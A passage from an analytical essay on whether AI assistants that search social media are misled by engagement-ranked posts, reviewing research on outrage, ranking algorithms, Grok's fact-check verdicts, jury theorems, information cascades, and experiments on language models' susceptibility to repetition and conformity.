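If users prefer some falsehoods, anger may be the reason. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, studied about a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. Like Mosleh and colleagues, they classified links by the quality of the source. On Facebook, links to misinformation sites got more "angry" reactions than links to trustworthy sites. On Twitter, the odds of moral outrage in the replies were, on average, 1.86 times as high for links to misinformation sites. Posts that provoked outrage also got more shares on both networks.

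McLoughlin and colleagues then ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had individually rated. In one, 730 people said how likely they were to share each headline. They were more willing to share the outrageous ones, but about equally willing to share true and false ones. In the other, 745 people rated the headlines for accuracy. They could tell true from false to some extent, and outrage did not significantly affect how well they did so.

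These results suggest that falsehoods spread because more of them are outrageous. Being false does not seem to help a headline by itself, so an accurate report of an outrageous event would have the same advantage. Among search results about the Newport dam, a post saying "the power company let this happen" would probably have more reactions than one saying "the dam has failed", whichever was true.

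McLoughlin and colleagues, quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), point out that an algorithm may promote an article because users are angry that it contains misinformation. X's published search formula would do this too, since it gives a hostile reply or quote the same weight as an approving one.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for anger in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and, for each one, collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each had come from.

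| Compared with the newest tweets, the engagement feed's tweets… | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| expressed more anger | 0.47 |
| expressed more anger (political tweets only) | 0.75 |
| were more partisan | 0.24 |
| showed more hostility to the other political side | 0.24 |
| were slightly more like what users said they wanted | 0.06 |
| were less like what users said they wanted (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

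A standard deviation measures how much the tweets typically vary, so 0.47 is a moderate difference, large enough for a regular user to notice over time. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that users said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents. Ranking posts by what users say they want would therefore introduce a different bias, and an assistant that relied on that ranking might read only one side.

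These findings don't establish that engagement ranking selects misinformation, although it may. Engagement ranking selects angry posts, and misinformation makes people angry, but the selected posts could be mainly true ones about infuriating events. Milli and colleagues did not check whether the tweets were true.

More recent experiments also leave accuracy out of their headline results, which concern opinions, toxicity and values. These are separate from accuracy, since a polite post can still be false. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2026). Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative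 direction, while switching the other way had no comparable effect. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with about 20 million posts, in which a feed that reduced the influence of extreme users cut exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment. Stanford University (2026) reports that the content X's feed selects doesn't match the values users say they hold. These results make it harder to argue that engagement is a neutral measure of what people want.

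### Why most popular posts can still be true

Even if false posts are clearly more likely than true ones to become popular, most popular posts could still be true. The share of false posts at the top of the results also depends heavily on how many posts were false to begin with.

In a pool of 1,000 posts, again with one in ten false, suppose the ranker keeps 90 of the 900 true posts. If false posts are 1.7 times as likely to be kept, it also keeps 17 of the 100 false ones. Even with this 70% advantage, false posts make up only about 16% of what the assistant reads.

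In general, if *f* is the false share of the pool and a false post is *r* times as likely to be selected as a true one:

false share of the selection = *fr* ÷ (*fr* + 1 − *f*)

| False posts are… as likely to be selected | 2% of the pool is false | 10% is false | 50% is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 1.7 times | 3% | 16% | 63% |
| 10 times | 17% | 53% | 91% |

If 10% of the posts in the pool are false, most popular posts will be false only if false posts are more than nine times as likely to be selected as true ones. The share of false posts in the pool often matters more than the ranker. For a settled question, such as the height of a dam, the pool may be almost entirely accurate, and even if false posts are ten times as likely to be selected, five in six of the selected posts will be true. In the first hour at Newport, most of the pool was probably false, and no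 plausible ranking would have helped much.

The figure of 1.7 comes from Vosoughi and colleagues' finding about how likely people were to retweet a story. It applies only loosely to a ranker, which keeps the top of the list instead of selecting posts in proportion to how likely people are to retweet them. As the contagion example showed, a small advantage per share can become a large one among the most popular posts, so the right number for a strict ranker could be well above 1.7. It could also be lower, because the 2018 data left out the ordinary accurate posts that compete for the same places.

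A modest increase in the share of false posts can still matter when an assistant reads only a few. Grok's keyword search returned three posts by default in the February 2026 copy of its prompt. If each post has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the three is false is 27%. If each has a 16% chance, that rises to about 40%. Whether one false post among three leads to a false answer depends on the model.

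### Posts that people asked Grok about

A direct measurement would start with popular posts and count how many are false. Wack and Warren come closest to this, although they set out to study how often people doubt accurate posts and whether anyone tells them the posts are accurate. On X, a reader who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and Grok answers publicly, typically within about a minute.

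They took a 10% random sample of such requests from January and February 2026, 47,899 in all. After leaving out replies and posts that had since disappeared, they had 29,294 questioned posts. They used Anthropic's Claude to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined, and had two people check 100 of them. Where Claude and a human coder both recorded a clear true or false, they agreed at least 95% of the time. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true.

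According to Grok, about half the posts that readers doubted were accurate. The proportion varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science, climate and the environment. Wack and Warren also looked up each post in Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. X had displayed a note on only 3.3% of the questioned posts. It displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate, but X's rules do not allow such notes to appear under the post.

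In an appendix, Wack and Warren weighted each post by its number of likes, and the share judged true fell from 51.4% to 50.7%. They also divided the posts into five equal groups by likes.

| Group | Median likes | Judged true | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest likes | 161 | 54.9% | 45.1% |
| Second | 1,400 | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| Third | 4,394 | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Fourth | 11,151 | 49.8% | 50.2% |
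| Most likes | 36,039 | 49.1% | 50.9% |

Posts with more likes were false slightly more often, and the trend runs through all five groups. The median number of likes rises more than 200-fold from the bottom group to the top, but the share of false posts rises by only about six percentage points. Knowing how many likes one of these posts had would barely help someone guess whether it was true.

Based on the same numbers, a ranker that kept only the top fifth of these posts would be about 1.1 times as likely to keep a false post as a true one (*r* ≈ 1.1). In a pool with 10% false posts, that would raise the false share to just under 11%, compared with 16% using the older Twitter figure. There is also no sign of the runaway effect from the contagion example. If false posts on X were steadily more infectious, they should dominate the group with a median of 36,039 likes, but they make up barely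 half of it.

The number of verification requests was a somewhat better guide to whether Grok judged a post false than the number of likes. Posts judged false drew more requests, so the share judged true fell to 46.9% when Wack and Warren counted every request separately. This makes sense, since asking for verification shows doubt in a way that liking a post doesn't.

The 1.1 figure may be unreliable, partly because it depends on Grok's verdicts about which posts were true. Wack and Warren gave 600 of the requests to Perplexity's search model. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, but two models can make the same mistake. Wack and Warren also cite a study in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on only 57.9% of 188 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, so Grok-3's low agreement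 may partly reflect how hard the posts were to judge.

Random mistakes would make any real relationship between likes and truth look weaker. If Grok got a fifth of its verdicts wrong regardless of popularity, a real difference of ten points between the top and bottom groups would appear as six. Mistakes that depend on popularity would be a worse problem. Grok can search X before it replies, and its search may favour popular posts. A falsehood that had spread widely would then appear in Grok's results as if confirmed, and Grok would be more likely to call it true. The flat pattern in the table would then be partly due to the bias the table is supposed to measure. Wack and Warren's data can't rule this out, but checking a few hundred of the most-liked posts by hand would help to test it.

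The sample also contains only posts that somebody doubted. An accurate flood warning with 30,000 likes that nobody questioned would be missing, and so would a popular falsehood that everybody believed. Including unquestioned posts could make popular posts look more or less accurate than they do here. Grok judged 48.6% of the questioned posts false, but that is not an estimate of how much of X is false, and using it in the formula as the false share of a typical search would be a mistake.

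Wack and Warren counted likes in August 2026, about six months after the requests, so the counts may also have changed in between. A displayed Community Note tends to reduce the likes a post gets afterwards, but so few posts had one that this can't have changed the totals much. By August, 11.5% of the questioned posts were gone, and if people are quicker to delete posts that turn out to be wrong, some of the missing ones were popular falsehoods.

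The lowest group has a median of 161 likes. Posts with almost no likes are rare in the sample because so few people see them that hardly anyone asks Grok about them. The data therefore allow a comparison between popular and very popular posts, but provide little evidence about posts as obscure as the one by the engineer at the dam.

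## When a count of likes is evidence that something is true

A large group can know more than any one of its members, which is the best reason to think that likes could help an assistant find the truth. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out conditions under which a majority becomes more reliable as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. A group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero.

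If *n* people vote and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding this up for every *k* greater than *n*/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
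| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 45% of the time | 37% | 16% |

Suppose that one post says Walters Dam has failed and another says it is standing. In Newport, 101 people read both, and each likes the one they believe without seeing anyone else's likes. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, a search that ranks by likes will put the true post first 98% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the same search will usually put the false post first, and this becomes more likely as more people take part.

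Likes on X don't work this well. If they did, nearly all of the most-liked posts in Wack and Warren's sample would have been true, but Grok judged only 49% of them true.

### How likes differ from votes

Condorcet's voters all answer the same question of fact, whereas people like posts for reasons such as humor, friendship with the writer or shared anger. Suppose 1,000 people judge the two posts about the dam on their truth, and 600 like the true one and 400 the false one. If another 300 people like the false post because they are angry with the power company, it wins by 700 to 600. Those 300 likes are enough to change the result because most of the 1,000 judgments cancel out, leaving the true post only 200 ahead.

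A like button also doesn't record votes against a post. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, discusses a formula by Condorcet in which the chance that a majority is right depends only on the voters' competence and the difference in votes between the two sides. If both answers start out equally likely and each voter is right 60% of the time, each additional vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5. A lead of ten gives odds of about 58 to 1, whether the vote was 10 to 0 or 505 to 495. A post with 5,000 likes might have convinced almost everyone who read it, or 5,000 people out of a million. The number of views doesn't show how many people disagreed, since someone who scrolled past may have agreed with the post, disbelieved it or not read it.

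The condition that voters are right more often than not can also fail for a particular question, even when the voters are sensible. By four o'clock in Newport, the National Weather Service had said that the dam had failed, and residents could reasonably believe the warning. The dam had not failed, so most people who formed a view then would have been wrong.

The warning also made their judgments depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose official warnings are correct two times in three, and each resident has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer when the warning is correct and a 20% chance when it is wrong. Each resident is then right 60% of the time, as in the table. But a majority of 101 residents will be right almost every time the warning is correct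 and almost never when it is wrong. The majority is therefore right only 67% of the time, instead of 98%, and adding more voters would not raise that figure.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence condition as "notoriously violated" and prove a theorem with more realistic premises. Under those premises, large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. The example fits, since the majority's 67% is better than the single resident's 60%. So likes could still be some evidence even when everyone who gave them had read the same warning, though much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

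Some likes represent no separate judgment. One person can run hundreds of accounts, sellers offer likes in bulk, and the organizers of a campaign can ask their followers to like a post that few of them have read. By Condorcet's arithmetic, if 101 honest people vote and each is right 60% of the time, the true answer has a 98% chance of winning. Adding 20 fake accounts that vote for the false answer lowers that chance to about 51%. Platforms remove some fake accounts, but real people who like a post because a group told them to are harder to detect.

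### How early likes steer later ones

People can usually see how many likes a post has before they decide whether to like it. This can produce an *information cascade*, a run of choices in which people follow earlier choosers instead of their own information. Two 1992 papers showed that sensible people can end up in a cascade even if nobody pressures them to conform.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the tips favour B. By chance, the one person with a tip for A chooses first. The second person has a tip for B, but can infer the first person's tip from their choice. The two tips cancel out, so the second person also chooses A because of its slight initial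 advantage. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have chosen A with either tip. The third therefore faces the same decision as the second, and so does everyone after. All 100 people choose A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculate how often people go wrong by copying earlier choices. In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and each has a private signal that is right with probability *p*. The first person follows their signal. The second follows their own signal if it agrees with the first person's choice and tosses a coin if it conflicts. If the first two make the same choice, the third copies them regardless of their own signal,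 and so does everyone after that. If the first two differ, the process starts again with the third person.

When *p* is 60%, there is a 76% chance that a cascade has started after only two people. The chance that the cascade eventually settles on the right answer is

*p*(*p* + 1) ÷ 2(1 − *p* + *p*²) = 0.96 ÷ 1.52 ≈ 63%

When people can see earlier choices, the majority is right 63% of the time, however many people join. That is barely better than asking one person. A majority of 101 equally well-informed people, voting without seeing one another's choices, would be right 98% of the time. A post with a million likes might in principle reflect the judgment of only the first two or three people who saw it.

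These cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. In the model, a public announcement slightly less informative than one person's private signal can be enough to make people use their own signals again. The state agency's statement that Walters Dam had not failed was much more informative than that, and many people in Newport presumably changed their minds when they heard it. But people seldom remove a like when they stop believing a post, so the count, and the post's place in any ranking that uses it, can stay high after many of them have changed their minds.

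The model differs from social media. Its people want to be right and must choose one of two options, whereas most readers of a post do nothing. People in the model also see only what others chose, not why. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if people could see one another's private signals, a long enough run of contrary evidence would overturn a mistaken consensus. Replies on X sometimes provide such evidence, for example a photograph of the dam taken ten minutes ago. An assistant that fetches a whole thread may therefore learn more from a few replies than from the number of likes on the original post.

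### Experiments with visible counts

The best-known experiment on this is Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight separate "worlds", each starting with zero downloads and showing only its own counts, so that they could watch the same songs compete eight times.

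In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than they were among people who chose without seeing the counts. The most popular songs also differed between worlds. The best songs, as measured by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both effects were stronger in a second version that listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. That version most resembles a search ranked by engagement. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found that most language models herd even more than people do in a similar test.

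In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran another music market with 12,207 participants and deceived some of them by reversing the songs' popularity, so that the least popular appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Hashemi and colleagues note that songs with strong appeal of their own eventually recovered.

Much smaller interventions can also matter. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen new comments on a news site a single upvote, and their ratings ended up about 25% higher on average than those of comments left alone. A single fake downvote had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. This suggests that someone buying likes could gain more from a few at the start than from many later.

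Counts can also reinforce themselves even when nobody pays attention to them. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of Reddit's "popular" feed, each with ten posts, and asked which posts they would like to read more about. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place reduced its odds of being picked by about 40%, although participants rarely gave position as a reason. Showing or hiding the numbers of votes and comments made no significant difference. All the posts were already popular enough to reach the feed, so readers may have learned little from the numbers. But if a site sorts posts by votes, the posts at the top will collect more votes because of where they are.

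Popularity may still be useful in a ranking. In a mathematical model by Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), users choose items partly by quality and partly by popularity. Within a narrow range of conditions, some preference for popular items helped the best ones rise, because later users benefited from earlier users' searching. A stronger preference made the results worse by amplifying early luck. Quality in this model is a number attached to each item, so the result would apply to truth only if users could recognize true posts.

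### Whether crowds correct themselves

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that people usually resist popularity enough for the better option to recover. A worse option keeps its lead only if the share of people who choose it next is at least as large as the share who have chosen it so far. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose the worse option if left alone, but by accident 95% of the first group chose it. If the next group compromises halfway between its own preference and the crowd's, 55% of that group will choose it. If the two groups are the same size, the overall share falls to 75%, so 45% of the third group choose the worse option, and its lead keeps shrinking.

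Van de Rijt found this pattern in six earlier experiments, including Music Lab. In Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, people matched the lengths of lines after hearing actors unanimously give a wrong answer, and they repeated that answer 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the rate fell to 9%. Even in laboratory games designed to produce cascades, people paid more attention to their own information than the theory predicts. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option eventually took a stable lead in every trial.

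This is a good reason not to assume that every popular post got its likes through runaway herding. But van de Rijt defines the better option as the one that at least half of people would choose without being influenced, which need not be the true one. If most people would believe a false claim about the dam on their own, the process would lead the crowd back to it. The argument also assumes that unpopular options stay visible, which they don't when a ranker passes on only the top few posts. If a correction falls below the cutoff, people who search never see it and so can't give it the likes it needs to catch up.

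A later paper, *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020), supports the concern about difficult questions. Groups chose between two answers, either independently or one after another with earlier answers visible. The appendix compares the groups on 25 questions per session. In one session, the majority was right on 17 questions when people could see earlier answers and on 24 when they couldn't. The independent groups did better in every session except one, which was a tie.

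According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, seeing other people's answers made individuals more accurate on average but majorities less accurate. This can happen because people who copy a correct majority raise the average score without changing the majority's answer, while people who copy an incorrect majority keep the group from correcting its mistake. In an online experiment with 100 people per question, groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but when the first few people got a difficult question wrong, the majority was still wrong after all 100 had answered.

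Frey and van de Rijt note that seeing other people's votes can help if everyone first votes independently and can then revise their vote. A social network could imitate this by hiding the number of likes until a reader has reacted. That would remove one source of copying, but the ranking would still determine which posts people saw.

### Questions that votes can help answer

Votes are most useful when voters can test the answer. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, someone with the same error message can try a fix and vote it up or down based on whether it worked. Readers try it on different computers, so their results are partly independent. Some people vote without testing, and an answer can keep its votes after a software update makes it useless. Even so, 200 votes for a fix are better evidence than 200 likes for a post about a dam that almost none of the people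 who liked it can see.

When a question is about opinion or taste, popularity can be part of the answer. An assistant asked how people in Newport felt about the evacuation should look at what they liked and shared, although those who react to posts are not a random sample of the town. The counts in Music Lab were an unreliable guide to taste as well. The wording of the vote also matters. On Community Notes, users rate whether a note is helpful, and the system looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, which is closer to a judgment of accuracy than a like is.

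Engagement can also be useful in the first minutes of an event, before any news outlet has covered it. A sudden rise in reactions to a video of a flooded street may be the first sign that something has happened, and an assistant that ignored it could miss the event. But the reactions are better evidence that people are paying attention than that the caption is correct. A hundred people who each report water in their own street provide more evidence than a hundred likes on one report, because each may have seen something the others did not. In Vosoughi and colleagues' data, true rumours more often had many separate starting posts, which also suggests counting the people who report something instead of the likes on a single report. The assistant would still have to check where those people got their information, because some may have copied one another.

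### Letting users choose the signals

An assistant could also let the user decide which social signals to use. In *SoulSeek*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a search assistant for RedNote, a Chinese social network with over 350 million monthly users. They first held workshops with ten regular users to find out which signals people rely on. The signals fell into three groups: who wrote the post, features of the post such as its style or location, and how readers responded.

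SoulSeek adds a box for such preferences next to the ordinary search box. Someone planning a trip to Singapore can ask for real travellers' experiences and no advertising. Qwen-Max, a language model, rates each post in the search results from 1 to 5 on how well it fits the preferences, and explains the rating. The user can reject any of these judgments before the model writes its report. Likes are only one of the signals available, and a user can ignore them.

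Shu and colleagues then had 20 other RedNote users each run two searches of their own choosing. Half used SoulSeek and half used a version without the social signals. They rated the experience on a five-point scale.

| Average rating | Without social signals | With social signals |
|---|---|---|
| Results seem trustworthy | 3.50 | 4.55 |
| Results are useful | 2.75 | 3.85 |
| User feels in control | 2.60 | 4.20 |
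| User keeps a sense of direction | 3.05 | 4.50 |
| User finds unexpected, valuable information | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| User would continue using it | 2.55 | 4.20 |

These large differences come from a small experiment. Judging by the averages, each person probably gave two sets of ratings, one per search, and ratings from the same person are not independent. The version with social signals also explained its choices and let users overrule the model, and several users said they trusted the results because of the explanations. A version that explained its choices without using social signals might have done nearly as well.

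The interviews suggest that users did not want a simple popularity ranking. One trusted comments more than likes because comments take more effort. Another noticed that many genuine users had very few followers, so a ranking based on reach would rank them lower. Several preferred advice from people in situations like their own, such as computer science students looking for the same kind of job.

Shu and colleagues also report that the model often lacked the social knowledge to apply a preference correctly. It labelled a post about a local weekend trip between two neighbouring cities as a tourist guide, and it couldn't identify which seasonings are common in a household. It could also be too strict. One user complained that it had rejected a good post because of a single misleading comment. Its reports tended to favour professional creators over ordinary users, which brought back some of the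 bias towards prominent accounts that users had hoped to avoid.

The participants were educated, experienced users aged 23 to 33, and the project had funding from Lenovo, which also employed some of the researchers. A more important limitation for factual questions is that the experiment measured whether people trusted the results, not whether they were true. Shu and colleagues also excluded simple factual questions, so a participant could not have asked whether a dam had failed.

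## How far models believe the text they are given

A false post in the context does harm only if it changes the answer. The argument's third premise is that models don't discount falsehoods enough to make up for a ranking that puts more of them in the context. A model could discount a claim because it comes from a poor source, or because it conflicts with other text in the context or with the model's training. Recent experiments show that models do respond to sources, but that repeating a claim once can be enough to cancel this effect.

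### Official sources against strangers

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting versions of the same fact and recorded which version each model favoured. The facts were about invented people, buildings, companies and other things, so no model could have learned the answer in training. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and another as 14 August 1987, and neither date is more believable than the other.

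The researchers also invented the sources, so that what a model had learned about a real newspaper's politics would not affect the results. They named newspapers by putting fictional places into common patterns such as "The … Herald". Government sources had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", social media accounts had names like @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals had common American names.

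To measure how much the sources mattered, Schuster and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to an answer with and without them:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a 50% chance when neither table has a named source. If the chance rises to 62% when the 1986 table comes from the registry and the 1987 table from a social media account, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables. They showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour an answer just because of its position.

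All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models usually favoured government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. An earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), looked at the relevance and style of evidence, but not at who provided it.

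This is encouraging for an assistant that searches social media. In Newport, a model with these preferences would have favoured the state emergency agency's statement over a stranger's viral video. But it would also have favoured the National Weather Service's false alarm until the agency corrected it.

The main test forced models to choose between two versions, but Schuster and colleagues also ran it with the option "Can't be answered", which was the sensible response because nothing in the prompt could settle the question. Most models still usually chose one of the two versions. When the tables had no sources, the average probability of "Can't be answered" ranged from 0.2% to 59% across models. Grok seems to report uncertainty more readily when people use it on X. It gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% of the questioned posts it answered in Wack and Warren's sample and declined to judge 2.1%.

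### When the same claim appears twice

Schuster and colleagues then compared governments, the sources that models favoured most, with social media accounts, the sources they favoured least. They changed how the social media version appeared and measured how much the models' preferences shifted.

| How the social media version appears | Accounts behind it | Average change in preference | Which version models favour |
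|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different accounts | 2 | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both accounts | 2 | 6.2 points | Government |
| The same table twice from one account | 1 | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repeating the text made a claim much more persuasive to models, while the number of accounts behind it made little difference. One account that repeated itself was almost as persuasive as two accounts that agreed. The researchers compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate when they have come across it before. Models even favoured a repeated table with no source over a sourced table that appeared only once.

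The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), returned to its original order of preference.

Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, on 1,500 pairs of tables. When one table in a pair appeared twice, the copy had to give the same probabilities that the original model gave when each table appeared once. They used only newspapers and private individuals as sources in the training examples, then tested the copy on governments and social media accounts. They also told the trained model to consider credibility.

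| Gemma-3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Effect of repetition on that preference | 45.9 points | 9.55 points |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Effect of repetition on that preference | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |

The remedy reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. In the comparison between government and social media sources, repetition would have made the original model favour social media by about 30 points, while the trained model would still have favoured the government by about two points.

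The experiment used one small model reading tidy tables, and Schuster and colleagues say they don't know whether the method would work on more realistic material. They also point out that a developer could remove exact duplicates before the model reads them. Repeated claims would be harder to remove on X, where people reword them. A program that removed every similar post would also remove independent reports that agree, such as posts from three residents who had each looked at the dam and found it standing.

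### Three posts about the dam

Repetition matters here because a viral claim often reaches an assistant in several posts. People quote the original, paraphrase it or repost it as their own, and a search on the subject returns several of these versions.

Suppose a search returns three posts, which was Grok's default in the February 2026 copy of its prompt. If each post is independently false with probability *p*, the probability that at least two are false is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The table also gives this probability for the case where all three posts copy a single source, so that they are all true or all false.

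| Chance that each post is false | At least two false, independent posts | At least two false, copied posts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 10% |
| 16% | 7% | 16% |
| 53% | 54% | 53% |

The 10% row represents a ranking unrelated to truth. The other two rows use the false shares calculated earlier for rankers that are 1.7 times and ten times as likely to select a false post as a true one. Raising the false share from 10% to 16% increases the number of false posts by a little over half, but more than doubles the chance that independent false posts form a majority. On a yes-or-no question such as whether the dam has failed, two false posts will also agree with each other.

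Repetition can also help a model. If each of three independent posts has a 16% chance of being false, a model that follows the majority will be wrong 7% of the time, compared with 16% for a model that trusts one post. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. The advantage disappears when the posts are copies of one another.

A model therefore needs to tell independent reports from copies. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* did this badly even when the tables made it easy, giving almost as much weight to one account named twice as to two different accounts. Real posts on X will usually fall between the two columns, because some writers will have seen the same alarm and others will have their own information.

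### Following other people's answers

Conformity experiments test a similar situation, in which a model reads several short answers that agree. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), Qu, Fu and Hu had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then answer again after seeing answers from six simulated colleagues. In the baseline condition, three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six agreed on either the right answer or a wrong one.

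| What the colleagues said | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers changed to right |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed answers | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 62.9% | – |
| All gave the right answer | – | 51.5% |

When colleagues unanimously gave a wrong answer, models changed right answers to wrong ones 47 percentage points more often, but unanimous right answers raised the rate of changes from wrong to right by only 19 points. Part of the difference may be that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. The colleagues also gave no reasons, and an answer alone may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not enough to help it solve a problem. In the hours after an emergency, a model has no earlier answer of its own, so it might follow agreement among posts even more readily.

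Wrong colleagues led Qwen2.5-7B to abandon 95.5% of its right answers, but Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4%. Gemma also rarely changed its answer when its colleagues were right, correcting only 5.0% of its mistakes. A model that ignored posts this much would be hard to mislead but would gain little from searching.

Qu et al. also gave one colleague a title such as "team leader". When the colleagues' answers were mixed, this raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6%, a much smaller effect than unanimity had. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful changes only when all the colleagues were wrong. Asking them to reflect on their answers made them less likely to change any answer, including a wrong one.

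Claims of expertise had a larger effect in another experiment. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four models, including Grok-3 Mini, a small model from the developer of the assistant on X. The experiment added a sentence to questions saying, for example, that nine domain experts had all answered no. On yes-or-no questions about a short passage, the models answered wrongly 10% to 12% of the time without such a sentence, 16.0% of the time when it attributed the wrong answer to nine language models, and 36.5% of the time when it attributed that answer to nine experts. Attributing the answer to friends had no more influence than attributing it to language models.

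Preferring experts is reasonable if the label is accurate, but on social media anyone can write "dam engineer here" above a rumour. A model might be more sceptical of a label that a stranger claims for themselves, but Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment doesn't test this, because its labels came from the user who asked the question.

Models can also copy people's behaviour when that behaviour contains no useful information. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which trade one for one. In one study, they told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests a liking for Tenits. The models then favoured Tenits in their own choices, though less strongly when doing so cost more.

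In the next study, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who wanted more money would choose the same, so the choice is almost no evidence of which currency people like. Yechiam and Tarabeih report that the models still showed a bias toward the chosen currency. The study used choices between gambles rather than judgments of fact, but likes present a similar problem. A model that treats every choice as an endorsement might count a like for a joke about the dam as support for the joke's literal meaning.

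### Likes, followers and recommendations

The largest experiment on how models respond to popularity is a new version of Music Lab, the study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Hashemi and colleagues used 13 models and 168,480 agents, each a separate run of a model with its own invented age, background and musical taste. The 48 songs were new, so no model could know them from training. Each agent saw all 48 titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

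Some agents saw the song titles in random order with no other information. Others also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. A third group saw these counts with the songs sorted from most to least recommended. For each model, the researchers ran one world without counts and eight separate worlds for each of the two conditions with counts.

They measured how far the counts had moved the agents' recommendations away from the independent ones, using Kullback–Leibler divergence:

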